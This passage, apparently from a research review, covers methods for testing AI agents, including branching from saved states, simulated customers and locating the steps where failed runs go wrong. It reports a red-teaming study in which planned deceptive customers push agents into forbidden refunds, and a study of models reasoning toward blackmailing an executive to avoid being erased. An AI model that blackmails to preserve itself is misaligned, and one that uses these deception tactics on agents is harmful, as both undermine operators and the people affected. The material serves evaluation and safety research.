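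The answers in that experiment shared only the problem, so a scenario is itself a shared beginning. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) split the variance in the same way, with questions in place of prefixes. They ran two search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a set of general-assistant problems, and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. This correlation matters if the tester wants to generalise to questions outside the set. A tester who cares only about these questions has no between-question sampling error.

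The longest beginning that runs can share is a finished transcript, and a language model's repeated judgements of the same transcript are also highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking a judge model the same question ten times therefore gives little protection against its mistakes.

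A clean record contains no information about $r$. After 100 independent clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. After 100 clean continuations from ten random prefixes, the same bound holds only if failure is equally likely from every prefix. In the worst case, each prefix either always fails or never does, so the extra continuations add no information and ten clean prefixes rule out only failure rates above 26%. Without other evidence about $r$, the tester can claim only this weaker bound.

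### Which prefixes get into the sample

The formula assumes that prefixes are sampled in proportion to how often the agent under test reaches them. Testers often start from failed runs instead. In the airline example, every failed run contains the false claim, so $q(h)$ just after the customer's reason averages 10% across failed runs but 0.2% across all runs.

Including the original continuation can also bias the estimate of $q(h)$. If the true $q(h)$ is 10% and a tester branches from a run because it failed, counting that run with nine new continuations gives an expected 1.9 failures in ten, or 19%. Fu and colleagues measured a similar effect with a baseline method that didn't choose branching points by outcome. It looked for passages to which the model had assigned a low probability, went back to the point just before each one, and generated a new continuation. In 1,536 such pairs from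 early in training, the original branches scored 7.8 percentage points lower on average than the new ones. Two new continuations of the same prefix scored practically the same on average. A tester who uses the original run to choose the branching point should leave that run out of the estimate.

Saved prefixes also become outdated when the agent changes. Suppose a new version of the airline agent mentions early on that the reservation has no insurance, and the false claim drops from 2% of runs to 0.4%. If the new agent still mishandles the claim 10% of the time, its overall failure rate is 0.04%. Continuations from the old agent's prefixes would still give 0.2%, because they combine how often the claim came up with the old agent and how often the new agent mishandles it. The new agent might also offer travel credit, which the old one never did, and no saved prefix would test what happens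 after that.

*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026), which restarts robots from points in their failed runs, similarly cautions that the turning points it finds "reflect the current policy". It is unclear how large the error becomes for language-model agents. When three other models continued Mythos 5's transcript of the July GitHub incident, the replays showed what those models do in that position, but not whether they would ever have reached it on their own.

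Finally, some states drop out because testers cannot reproduce them. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded commands, which worked for 74% of the runs they tried. They replaced failed attempts with runs of similar length and ending, which restores the sample size but not the missing states. If the 74% of prefixes that are reproducible have an average failure probability of 2%, and the rest average 10%, the tester reports 2% when the true rate is about 4%. If the failure probability of the missing 26% is unknown, the true rate could be from 1.5% to 27%.

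Missing states may not be typical. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, interface timing sometimes made replays go wrong, and the researchers excluded the cases they could not rebuild. Slow or irregular screens may well confuse the agent too. A clearer case comes from Shen and colleagues, who excluded and repeated 178 continuations in which the system had stopped a process, mostly for using too much memory. Most came from one task in which the natural wrong solution is an endless loop, so the exclusions removed mainly failures. The researchers acknowledge that this can only raise the measured chance of success on that task.

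### When the goal is to find failures

Most of these problems affect estimates of the failure rate, which a tester who is only looking for failures doesn't need. A transcript of a wrong refund is equally useful to a developer whether the state behind it occurs in 2% of runs or in 0.02%. It is also no less useful when the continuations are correlated or when the tester chose the prefix because it looked dangerous. Choosing such prefixes inflates the pooled rate, but it also makes the search productive.

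Shared beginnings still limit what a search can find. A hundred failures from one prefix may all be the same mistake. When Nakash and colleagues continued saved conversations without changing the customer's message, they found failures in slightly fewer scenarios than with an equal number of full runs (75 against 78, averaged over the three domains). If a prefix is outdated, the tester should check that the current agent can still reach that state before anyone works on a repair. Branching will not find failures that occur only in states the tester cannot rebuild.

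## Which failures do cooperative simulated users hide?

Testers can only branch from states that some run has reached, and in a customer-service test the simulated user largely determines which states those are. The simulated user is a language model. At each of its turns, it is prompted with the customer's goal, instructions for playing the role and the conversation so far, and it writes the next message or ends the run. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) starts from this design, which comes from τ-bench.

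The most likely messages from such a model are clear, patient and compliant. Nakash and colleagues, whose branching experiments supplied the insurance case, call this tendency "benevolence bias". It probably arises partly because the prompt already states the task in complete sentences, so the model has every detail, and partly because the model is usually a general-purpose assistant trained to be polite and helpful.

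*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated customers with people who played the same τ-bench roles. GPT-4o used three words or fewer in 1% of its messages, compared with 29% for people, and included a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49%, compared with 15% for people. In one retail scenario, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, the agent failed to find the account, and the person tried again with a user ID. The conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, the agent found the order immediately, and the run ended after three turns, so it doesn't show what the agent does after a failed lookup.

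### A refusal that ends the run

In the airline example, suppose the agent sees no insurance on the record and refuses to cancel. A compliant simulated user thanks the agent and ends the conversation, and the check records a pass. The agent's weakness would show one message later, if the customer claimed to have insurance after all.

So far the simulated user has made that claim in 2% of runs. If a more compliant model made it in 0.1% of runs, the overall failure rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.01%, and it would take about 30,000 full runs instead of 1,497 to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong refund. If the model never made the claim, no number of runs would reveal this failure.

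Extra runs with the compliant user mostly repeat the same refusal and the same thanks. They tighten the bound on the failure rate, but only for customers who behave like the simulated one.

Ending a test at the first refusal also hides the risk that the agent will give in when a customer repeats the claim. If each attempt succeeded 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would succeed 27% of the time.

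### Customers who know the rules

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) measured how much a customer's strategy matters in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They adapted 20 airline and 30 retail scenarios from τ-bench so that the customer wants something the policy forbids. For the retail scenarios, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before taking sensitive actions. They counted a violation only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

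The plain simulated user asks for the forbidden action without a plan. Before the conversation starts, the strategic one uses several language models to read the policy, choose a false premise and decide which facts to leave out. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, the airline agent broke the policy in 42.5% of runs with the plain user and 70.0% with the strategic one. Four runs per scenario with the plain user exposed violations in 12 of the 20 scenarios, while one run per scenario with the strategic user would expose violations in 14 on average.

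The retail results show a hidden failure more clearly. DeepSeek-V3 committed no violations in 120 runs with the plain user, which would put its average failure rate below about 2.5%. With the strategic user, it committed violations in about 20 of 120 runs, spread over 10 of the 30 scenarios. With GPT-4o as the agent, there were violations in 0 runs with the plain user and 3 with the strategic user, a difference that could be due to chance.

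Pressure alone added little, if anything. In the airline scenarios, customers who only insisted got a violation in 47.5% of runs, and those who used emotional pressure got one in 50.0%. With only 80 runs for each kind of customer, neither rate is clearly different from the plain user's 42.5%. The strategic user's advantage depended on both its planning and its knowledge of the policy. Its violation rate fell from 70.0% to 46.6% when the researchers removed the module that plans the deception, and to 55.0% when they removed the module that reads the policy. They found that false premises, withheld facts and persistence after a refusal recurred in the successful conversations, and cooperative simulated users seldom show any of these behaviours.

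### Customers who are merely difficult

Honest customers can be hard to serve too. Shim and colleagues simulated customers who ask for services the agent cannot provide, talk about unrelated topics, lose patience, or send very short or cut-off messages. They tested five agents in 157 τ-bench scenarios, four times each. The table gives the agents' success rates.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Unrelated topics | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
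|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Differences of two or three points could be chance, but every agent did worst with customers who changed the subject. Combining behaviours lowered success rates further. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 33.8% of runs with customers who were both impatient and prone to changing the subject.

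Missing information does not explain these declines, because a language model checked whether each customer had conveyed the whole goal, and the researchers regenerated the runs that failed. The limit of 30 reasoning steps per run explains some of the decline, since agents used up steps on apologies or on complaints from customers whose small talk they had ignored.

The researchers also trained small models on a second benchmark, MultiWOZ, which covers travel and restaurant bookings. One agent learned only from conversations with cooperative customers, and another also learned from difficult ones. With cooperative customers, the first agent succeeded 91.6% of the time and the second 93.5%, so they would have looked almost equally good in a standard test. With customers who asked for unavailable services, the first succeeded 61.2% of the time and the second 85.7%.

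Telling a simulated user to be difficult is not enough to expose the failures that a cooperative one hides. When Shim and colleagues only described impatience and incomplete messages in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell only from 93.5% to 92.4%. When separate modules produced the behaviour, it fell to 80.1%. In the Sim2Real study, a prompt asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors. The simulated user became less polite but used less emotional language. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, measured across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points.

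### Simulated customers compared with people

The Sim2Real study also compared how the same agent, GPT-5.2, performed with human and simulated customers. Its 451 participants held three conversations for each of 165 scenarios, and the agent passed 63.6% of them. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in the customer's role, and passed 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers call this an "easy mode".

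They attribute it to customers who volunteer everything at once and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate either behaviour. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's pass rate was only about 4 points lower when a simulated user disclosed information too early. Early disclosure may matter less for stronger agents, or some other part of the customer's behaviour may be responsible.

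Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. In the Sim2Real study, the agent passed less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or people than with real people. The researchers attribute the lower pass rates to the models' poor instruction-following. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports 61% success with people on a successor to τ-bench, and between 7% and 40% with simulated users built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistically difficult.

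*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can both understate and overstate how often GPT-4o succeeds with people. The study used 18 retail scenarios at six levels of difficulty, set by how many of five runs with a simulated user the agent had passed. With American participants, the agent passed 30.8% of conversations at the hardest level, where the simulated rate was zero, and 39.0% at a level where the simulated rate was 60%. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the same five runs were used to sort the scenarios and to calculate the simulated rates. If the agent failed a scenario five times partly through bad luck, it would probably do better in new runs, even with the same simulated user.

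The choice of simulated user also matters, but not in every test. Replacing only the simulated user changed GPT-5.5's average score from 0.644 to 0.796 in *UserProxyBench*. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which also tested GPT-5.5, success rates varied little across simulated users, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on two measures. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also found a small spread. Close agreement suggests that the choice of model matters little in these tests, but all the models could share the same benevolence bias.

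### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

Simulated users cause some of the failures recorded against agents. For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two annotators reviewed each conversation for mistakes by the simulated user. They found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. In 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones, the mistake was serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task.

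Errors on that scale would make a rare failure hard to find. If mistakes by the simulated user spoiled 13% of 10,000 airline runs, the 20 wrong refunds would sit among about 1,300 failures the agent did not cause. Better simulated users reduce the problem. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found serious mistakes in only 4 of 194 conversations. *BizAgentBench* rewrote the prompt and eliminated violations of its interaction rules, which had affected 4 of 50 tasks.

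Users are harder to simulate in long tasks. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), 137 of 500 workflows failed with an ordinary simulated user, although a judge model rated more than 99% of the agent's tool calls as correct. In half of its deviations, the simulated user skipped steps, did them out of order or switched to a fallback too early. It also stopped too soon in almost every failed conversation. An improved simulated user reduced the failures to 34.

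Testers who read only the failed runs miss simulated-user mistakes that do not make the agent fail. In *UserProxyBench*, the simulated user failed a separate conduct standard in 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, checks every run for such mistakes, including simulated customers who withhold necessary information or hang up just as they provide it. Testers who discard flagged runs should check which states they are losing, since simulated users may make mistakes most often in long or confusing conversations.

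Human customers' mistakes belong in a test because a deployed agent has to cope with people who misunderstand a question or forget an order number. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with humans, and attributed 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones to the user alone. But if a simulated user invents a verification code that the scenario doesn't contain, the failure may be purely an artefact of the simulation.

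### Tools that always work

Even with an uncooperative simulated customer, a test can hide failures if its tools always work. In the airline example, the lookup always returns the complete record, so the agent can be sure that the customer has no insurance. If a faulty lookup omitted the insurance field from the record, the agent would have to decide whether to believe the customer, check again or escalate. Varying only the customer's behaviour can't test that decision.

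The simplest way to add faults is to reject tool calls at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) does this with a probability of 10% or 30%, to imitate timeouts and service errors. At 10%, a run with 20 tool calls has an 88% chance of at least one rejection. The agent can detect these faults from the error message. *Bench2Robust* (2026) combines six visible faults with three silent ones, in which a tool returns partial, outdated or wrong data without an error message. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which contains 15,456 test cases with faults, agents that did well without faults succeeded much less often with them, especially when the faults affected what the tools returned.

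Similar faults occur outside the laboratory. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists problems from software projects' public issue reports, including tools that report success without changing anything. An agent relying on such a tool might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when none has been issued. Issue reports show that such faults happen, but not how often.

Adding faults can also require a new success check. If an agent has no way to complete a task, it should escalate, but *Bench2Robust* notes that the original benchmarks give no credit for this. A simulated environment can also be wrong in ways that no real one would be. In *OccuBench* (2026), where a language model plays the environment, one simulator left a qualified specialist out of a staff list, and the agent chose from that list and failed.

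### Would real customers do this?

A simulated user can be difficult in ways that real customers rarely are. Shim and colleagues' impatient customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation after one outburst, and their customer who asks for unavailable services makes three such requests on top of the original goal. Nine annotators preferred these simulated users to the prompt-only version in about 70% of comparisons, which makes them more realistic than that version, but nobody compared them with real people. The strategic customer in the red-teaming study has the full policy and several models to plan the conversation, which few real customers have.

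The human studies don't settle the matter, because their participants were playing a role. They had no money of their own at stake, so they had less reason to lie or lose their temper. The Sim2Real study also used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those that passed. One check was whether participants had invented facts not in their instructions, so a conversation in which someone improvised a false insurance claim could have been removed.

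When the goal is to find failures, a rare type of customer can still be worth simulating. The tester should first check that a person could have sent the message and that the scenario allows that message.

Estimating how often an agent will commit violations with real customers requires knowing how many of them behave strategically, which the tests don't measure. Suppose the simulated customers in DeepSeek-V3's retail test are accurate in every other respect. The same test result would then imply a violation in about one conversation in 6,000 if one real customer in 1,000 were strategic, and about one in 120 if one in 20 were.

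Records of real conversations could supply this number if they show how often a behaviour occurs at a given point in a given kind of task. Customers are more likely, for example, to claim insurance after a refusal than in a greeting. The records also need to show which behaviours occur together, because combinations did more damage than single behaviours in Shim and colleagues' tests. They should cover different groups of customers too. Among American participants, Seshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

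Detecting rare behaviour takes many records. The 495 human conversations in the Sim2Real study could not rule out a behaviour that occurs in 0.6% of conversations, even if none of them contained it. Testers would probably use a language model to label thousands of records, and small labelling errors can greatly inflate the estimated rate of a rare behaviour. If the model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% will appear to occur in about 1.1%. People therefore need to check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations.

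Knowing how often real customers make false claims is not enough, because the agent may respond differently to them than to simulated customers. Testers can check this by comparing failure rates in simulated conversations with those in real conversations where customers made false claims, or by having people continue from the same saved states. The frequency can also change after deployment. For example, a customer who gets a refund through a false insurance claim can use it again and tell others.

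## How can the points worth branching from be found?

After a run ends in a wrong refund, a tester can rerun the agent from successive points in that run and measure where failure became likely. When failures are rare, testers usually have only passing runs and must guess which prefixes are likely to lead to failure. The evidence on locating decision points after a failure is much better than on guessing them beforehand.

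### Measuring where a failed run went wrong

Shen and colleagues, who restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs, work with the success value $V(h)$. This is the chance that the agent succeeds from prefix $h$ within its remaining steps, so $V(h) = 1 - q(h)$. If $h_t$ is the prefix after step $t$, the drop at that step is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

A negative drop in $V$ is a partial recovery. A failed run ends with $V = 0$, so its drops add up to $V(h_0)$, the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the researchers can be confident that $V$ stays at or below 15%, so the agent may still have some chance of success after it, despite the name.

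In an airline run that ends in a wrong refund, $V$ is 99.8% at the start, 90% after the false insurance claim and zero after the refund. It drops 9.8 points at the claim and 90 at the refund, which makes the refund the decisive step. But the failure probability $q(h)$ rises fiftyfold at the claim, from 0.2% to 10%, and only tenfold at the refund. A tester looking for more failures of this kind should also note where $q(h)$ rises by a large factor, because few full runs reach the states after those steps.

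Shen and colleagues ran two agents eight times on each of 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The main agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B and succeeded in 68% of runs, and the weaker one used Qwen3.5-9B and succeeded in 34%. To rebuild the intermediate states of a failed run, the researchers started a fresh copy of the software environment, repeated the recorded commands in order, and after each one compared the output and the changed files with the recording. They used 26 rules, fixed in advance, to ignore harmless differences such as timestamps, and dropped the run if anything else differed.

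This replay worked for 74% of the main agent's runs (70 of 94) and 72% of the weaker agent's. Most mismatches came from commands that print something different each time, such as random tokens or lists in arbitrary order. The typical mismatch appeared early, at step 17. Replay worked for 90% of the runs that had hit the step limit but only 60% of the longer runs that ended with a submitted solution.

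The researchers saved the state at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the end. They then screened each run by running eight continuations from every saved state. This is enough to show roughly where a large drop lies, but when $V$ is near 50%, the difference between two estimates of $V$ has a standard error of about 25 percentage points.

In each run, the researchers bisected up to three intervals where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 25 points. They ran eight continuations from the midpoint, kept the half with the larger drop, and repeated this until only two consecutive steps remained. To confirm the largest drop, they raised the number of continuations on each side of it to 32, which reduces the standard error of each estimate to about 8 points.

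To find the point of no return, they took the first saved state from which no continuation had succeeded and ran more continuations from it, for a total of 24. If none of the 24 succeeded, the upper confidence bound on $V$ was 10%, below the 15% limit. One success would have raised it to 19%. They then searched backwards for the earliest step that also qualified.

This produced a curve of $V$ for each of 47 failed runs of the main agent and 60 of the weaker one. The main agent's curves took an average of 331 continuations each, including about 55 used only to test model judges.

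Even with this many continuations, the decisive step is hard to locate. Only 13 of the 47 curves had 32 continuations on both sides of the final decisive interval. In the others, the drop that the researchers had tried to confirm shrank, leaving an unconfirmed one as the largest. When they simulated the procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact decisive step in 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%. Leaving out the confirmation stage roughly halved the number of continuations, to 147, but reduced exact hits to 16%.

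The curves are also weak evidence about rare failures, because the researchers chose only issues that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight runs. For the main agent, that left 21 of the 150. They expect that when the agent fails on an issue it nearly always solves, the curve stays close to 100% until late, as in the airline example, where $V$ is still 90% just before the refund. Screening would probably miss the false claim, because a 25-point drop in eight continuations requires two failures, and at a 10% failure rate, two or more occur only 19% of the time.

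### Sudden and gradual losses

Some of the measured runs had no single decision point. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if the largest drop on its curve is at least half the sum of all its drops, and "erosion" otherwise. The main agent had 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, and the weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. The cut-off is arbitrary, but the distinction seems sound, as the method correctly classified 92% of 2,000 simulated curves of known shape.

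One of the clearest sudden losses occurred in an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. All the early continuations succeeded, although the agent's ordinary success rate on the issue was 75%. Step 19 accounted for 65% of the loss and was the point of no return. When the researchers started eight new runs from the beginning, each limited to the number of steps that remained, seven succeeded. A tester studying this failure would branch at step 18.

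A run on the mathematics library SymPy shows a gradual loss. Six of eight continuations succeeded from step 5, and the chance of success then declined over more than twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea about which function was producing invalid values. The largest single drop accounted for only a fifth of the loss, so a tester would do better here to spread branches over the whole stretch. The point of no return came a median of 13 steps after the decisive step in gradual losses, compared with 2 in sudden ones.

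*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar process, in which random errors in choosing tools add up over a run. If each error reduces the chance of success by a few percentage points, a search for one large drop will find nothing.

The decisive steps usually looked harmless, and 81% of them only read something. Reads made up 75% of all steps, though, so the type of command is almost no help in locating the loss. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first change to the code. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent had been reading the right class. At step 6 it committed itself to the wrong explanation, that the problem lay in a different class, and ran a search for the file that was harmless in itself. Nine of 32 continuations from just before that search succeeded, compared with none of 32 from just after it.

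*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that failures start early. In failed runs from the Who&When collection, the fault typically began 18% of the way through, and its first symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. In 40 of 88 runs, the origin matched the step that human annotators had labelled decisive, and in another 37 it came a median of three steps earlier. These origins come from analysing transcripts, so they show where an error entered the run but not how much it changed the chance of failure.

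*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead aligns a failed run with successful ones and marks where its choices diverge from theirs. Finding this step needs no continuations, but the agent may have had a good reason to diverge, so the step is only a candidate until a tester checks it by running the agent from before and after it.

### Model judges compared with the curves

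Having a language model read the failed transcript takes far less compute than running hundreds of continuations. Shen and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models as judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. They prompted each model to find the earliest error, defined as a thought or action that changes the state, is wrong given the evidence at the time, and directly contributes to the failure. On the main agent's 47 runs, the judges labelled a step 162 times and returned "no mistake" 26 times.

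The judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Of the other 155 labels, 67 came before that step, 45 between it and the point of no return, and 43 after the point of no return. At 107 of the 162 labelled steps (66%), the measured chance of success did not drop. In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong explanation in full, and o3 chose a test at step 49. In the scikit-learn run, all four judges found no mistake.

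People may not do much better. A human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and named the decisive step in 2 of them. The researchers measured the chance of success at 10 of the human-labelled steps and found no drop at 5 of them.

The judges were not asked to choose where to branch, so these results do not show that models are bad at it. The earliest mistake may do no harm if the agent usually recovers from it. A harmful step may also be a reasonable choice on the available evidence, in which case the prompt would not count it as an error. A label slightly before the decisive step can still be useful for branching, because continuations from there can succeed or fail at that step. A label after the point of no return is much less useful because nearly every continuation will fail.

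The measurements are also noisy. The researchers ran at least 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step. With 16 per side, a step that lowered the chance of success from 50% to 40% would show no drop about a third of the time. The full procedure recovers the exact decisive step in only 28% of simulated attempts, so a judge could pick the right step and still disagree with the procedure's label.

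A looser measure is the share of the total loss that falls within one step of the label. This share averaged 16% for the two GPT-6 judges, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step, so their labels contain some information. Starting the search from a judge's label helped only a little, reducing the number of continuations needed from 276 to between 255 and 267 with about the same accuracy.

Shen and colleagues also used the labels to decide when to abandon a run and start again from the beginning. By their calculation, restarting at a point chosen from the curve would raise average success on the affected issues from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label would lower it by 3 to 8 points. The loss comes entirely from interrupting runs that would have succeeded, which the calculation assumes the curve-based rule never does. Both GPT-6 judges had reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful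 runs. This is good evidence against using the labels to interrupt an agent, but we can infer little from it about branching, which leaves the original run intact.

### Branching from each sentence of a model's reasoning

A single agent step can contain pages of written reasoning, and the choice that matters may be anywhere in it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) branches from each sentence of the reasoning.

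Their main test is set in a fictional company, where the model works as an assistant called Alex. Emails in its inbox reveal that an executive is about to erase the model and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail from each of four publicly available models. For every sentence in these texts, they generated 100 continuations from the text before it and had another model sort the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

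A sentence's importance is the difference between the outcomes when the sentence is present and the outcomes when the model writes something with another meaning in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is its replacement, while $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome with the original and $A'$ is the outcome with the replacement. $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning, which the researchers check with a numerical measure of similarity. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

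Models often return to a removed idea a few sentences later, which can make an important idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure resilience, the number of times they must resample before the idea stops reappearing. A stricter measure of importance uses only the continuations in which no similar sentence reappears.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes, each about equally likely, this would be a change of two to four percentage points in the probability of each. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair, had more influence.

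Macar and colleagues conclude that the stated wish to survive does not meaningfully drive the blackmail in this scenario. They call this a null finding and caution that written reasoning may not reflect everything that happens inside the model. The result is still a useful warning for testers, because a search for alarming sentences would probably pick out "My primary goal is survival" before a plain sentence about whom to email.

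Importance differs slightly from a change in $q(h)$. A sentence that turns veiled threats into explicit blackmail is important by this measure, even if the tester counts both as failures. To find decision points, the tester would first reduce the six categories to pass and fail. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a text of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations.

The researchers also tested ways to change the text at a branch, such as inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or contexts, had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. A tester who replaces a message at a branch should therefore take the replacement from whichever model would have written it, because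 an out-of-place message may lead the tester to underestimate how much that turn matters.

Reasoning can also influence an answer gradually. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each took a reasoning text that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first part of that text. The more text they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually with no sharp rise at any one sentence.

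### Guessing before anything has failed

The studies so far mostly start from failed runs. A tester looking for an unseen failure may have only passing runs, such as one in which the airline customer falsely claims to have insurance and the agent correctly refuses to cancel. The table shows what five possible signals would reveal in that run.

| Signal | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Irreversible or state-changing actions | Nothing, because the agent makes no cancellation or refund |
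| Policy constraints | The customer's claim contradicts the record on a condition for cancelling |
| Disagreement among next actions | At least one wrong refund in ten sampled replies, 65% of the time |
| A model's judgement | No mistake, if the question is about mistakes; perhaps the claim, if the question is where the agent could go wrong |
| A learned predictor of $q(h)$ | A raised failure probability, if the training data contain similar failures |

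State-changing actions are easy to find because the tester knows which tools write to the database. The argument for starting with them is that some cannot be undone, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits every later attempt at correction.

The main evidence comes from *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed τ-bench runs by three models. It compared the numbers of state-changing actions and of actions that only gather information in each run with those in a successful reference run. Each extra or missing state-changing action multiplied the odds of success by 0.04 to 0.45, depending on the model and domain. For information-gathering actions, the factor was 0.81 to 0.99. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline scenarios, an 80% chance of success would fall to 14% after one state-changing deviation and to 76%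 after one information-gathering deviation. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so they would provide a short list of places to branch.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because τ-bench scores success mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. An extra refund changes the database and an extra lookup doesn't, so the two were almost certain to differ in their effect on the score. The analysis also only correlates counts, so it can't show whether the agent went wrong at the refund or by misreading the record ten steps earlier.

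Shen and colleagues found that only 6% of decisive steps were edits, which seems to contradict SABER. But the studies measured different things in different settings. A coding agent can revise a bad edit, while an airline agent may be unable to recover a refund. In both cases, a harmful action may carry out a decision the agent has already made, so a tester who uses state-changing actions as a guide should branch some way before them, for example at the customer's last message before the refund.

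A tester can use policy constraints to find dangerous states in runs where the agent did nothing wrong. The tester lists every condition that the policy attaches to an action and looks for conversations in which a condition is false, unverified or in dispute. This needs no extra runs and would pick out the false insurance claim. The tester can then start a batch of continuations from that point.

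There is little direct evidence for this signal. SABER checks state-changing actions against the rules and the user's requirements, but its reported improvements also depend on reminders, user confirmation and a shorter conversation history. The strategic simulated customers caused fewer violations when they could not read the policy, which is suggestive evidence. The signal also misses any danger that the policy does not mention. Some conflicts are errors in the test. In one airline scenario, Cuadron and colleagues found that the supposedly correct solution issued a compensation certificate that the policy forbade.

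Measuring disagreement among next actions takes little compute, because the tester samples only the agent's next step several times instead of running each continuation to the end. If the agent always does the same thing at a step, that step cannot be a decision point. But disagreement alone doesn't make a step worth branching from. Suppose the agent looks up the reservation first half the time and asks for a reason first the other half, and both routes are equally safe. Its actions vary more at that harmless step than after the false claim, where it refuses 90% of the time.

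With two possible actions, the variance in failure probability that the choice creates is

$$P(1-P)\,(q_1-q_2)^2$$

where $P$ is the chance of the first action and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the failure probabilities after each. For the lookup it is zero, because $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equal. For the response to the false claim it is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1^2 = 0.09$. Disagreement measures only the $P(1-P)$ part. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: an uncertain step can be safe, and a confident one can be wrong.

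Experiments so far suggest that early disagreement is a poor predictor of failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and tested whether agreement at the second step predicted if the majority answer would be correct. Agreement at the second step had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, while agreement among the final answers had one between 0.62 and 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, and 0.5 is equal to guessing. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which uses difficult search and expert-level questions, also concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure. Both studies tested signals for predicting which tasks or runs will fail, so a signal that failed their tests might still help to choose between steps of one run.

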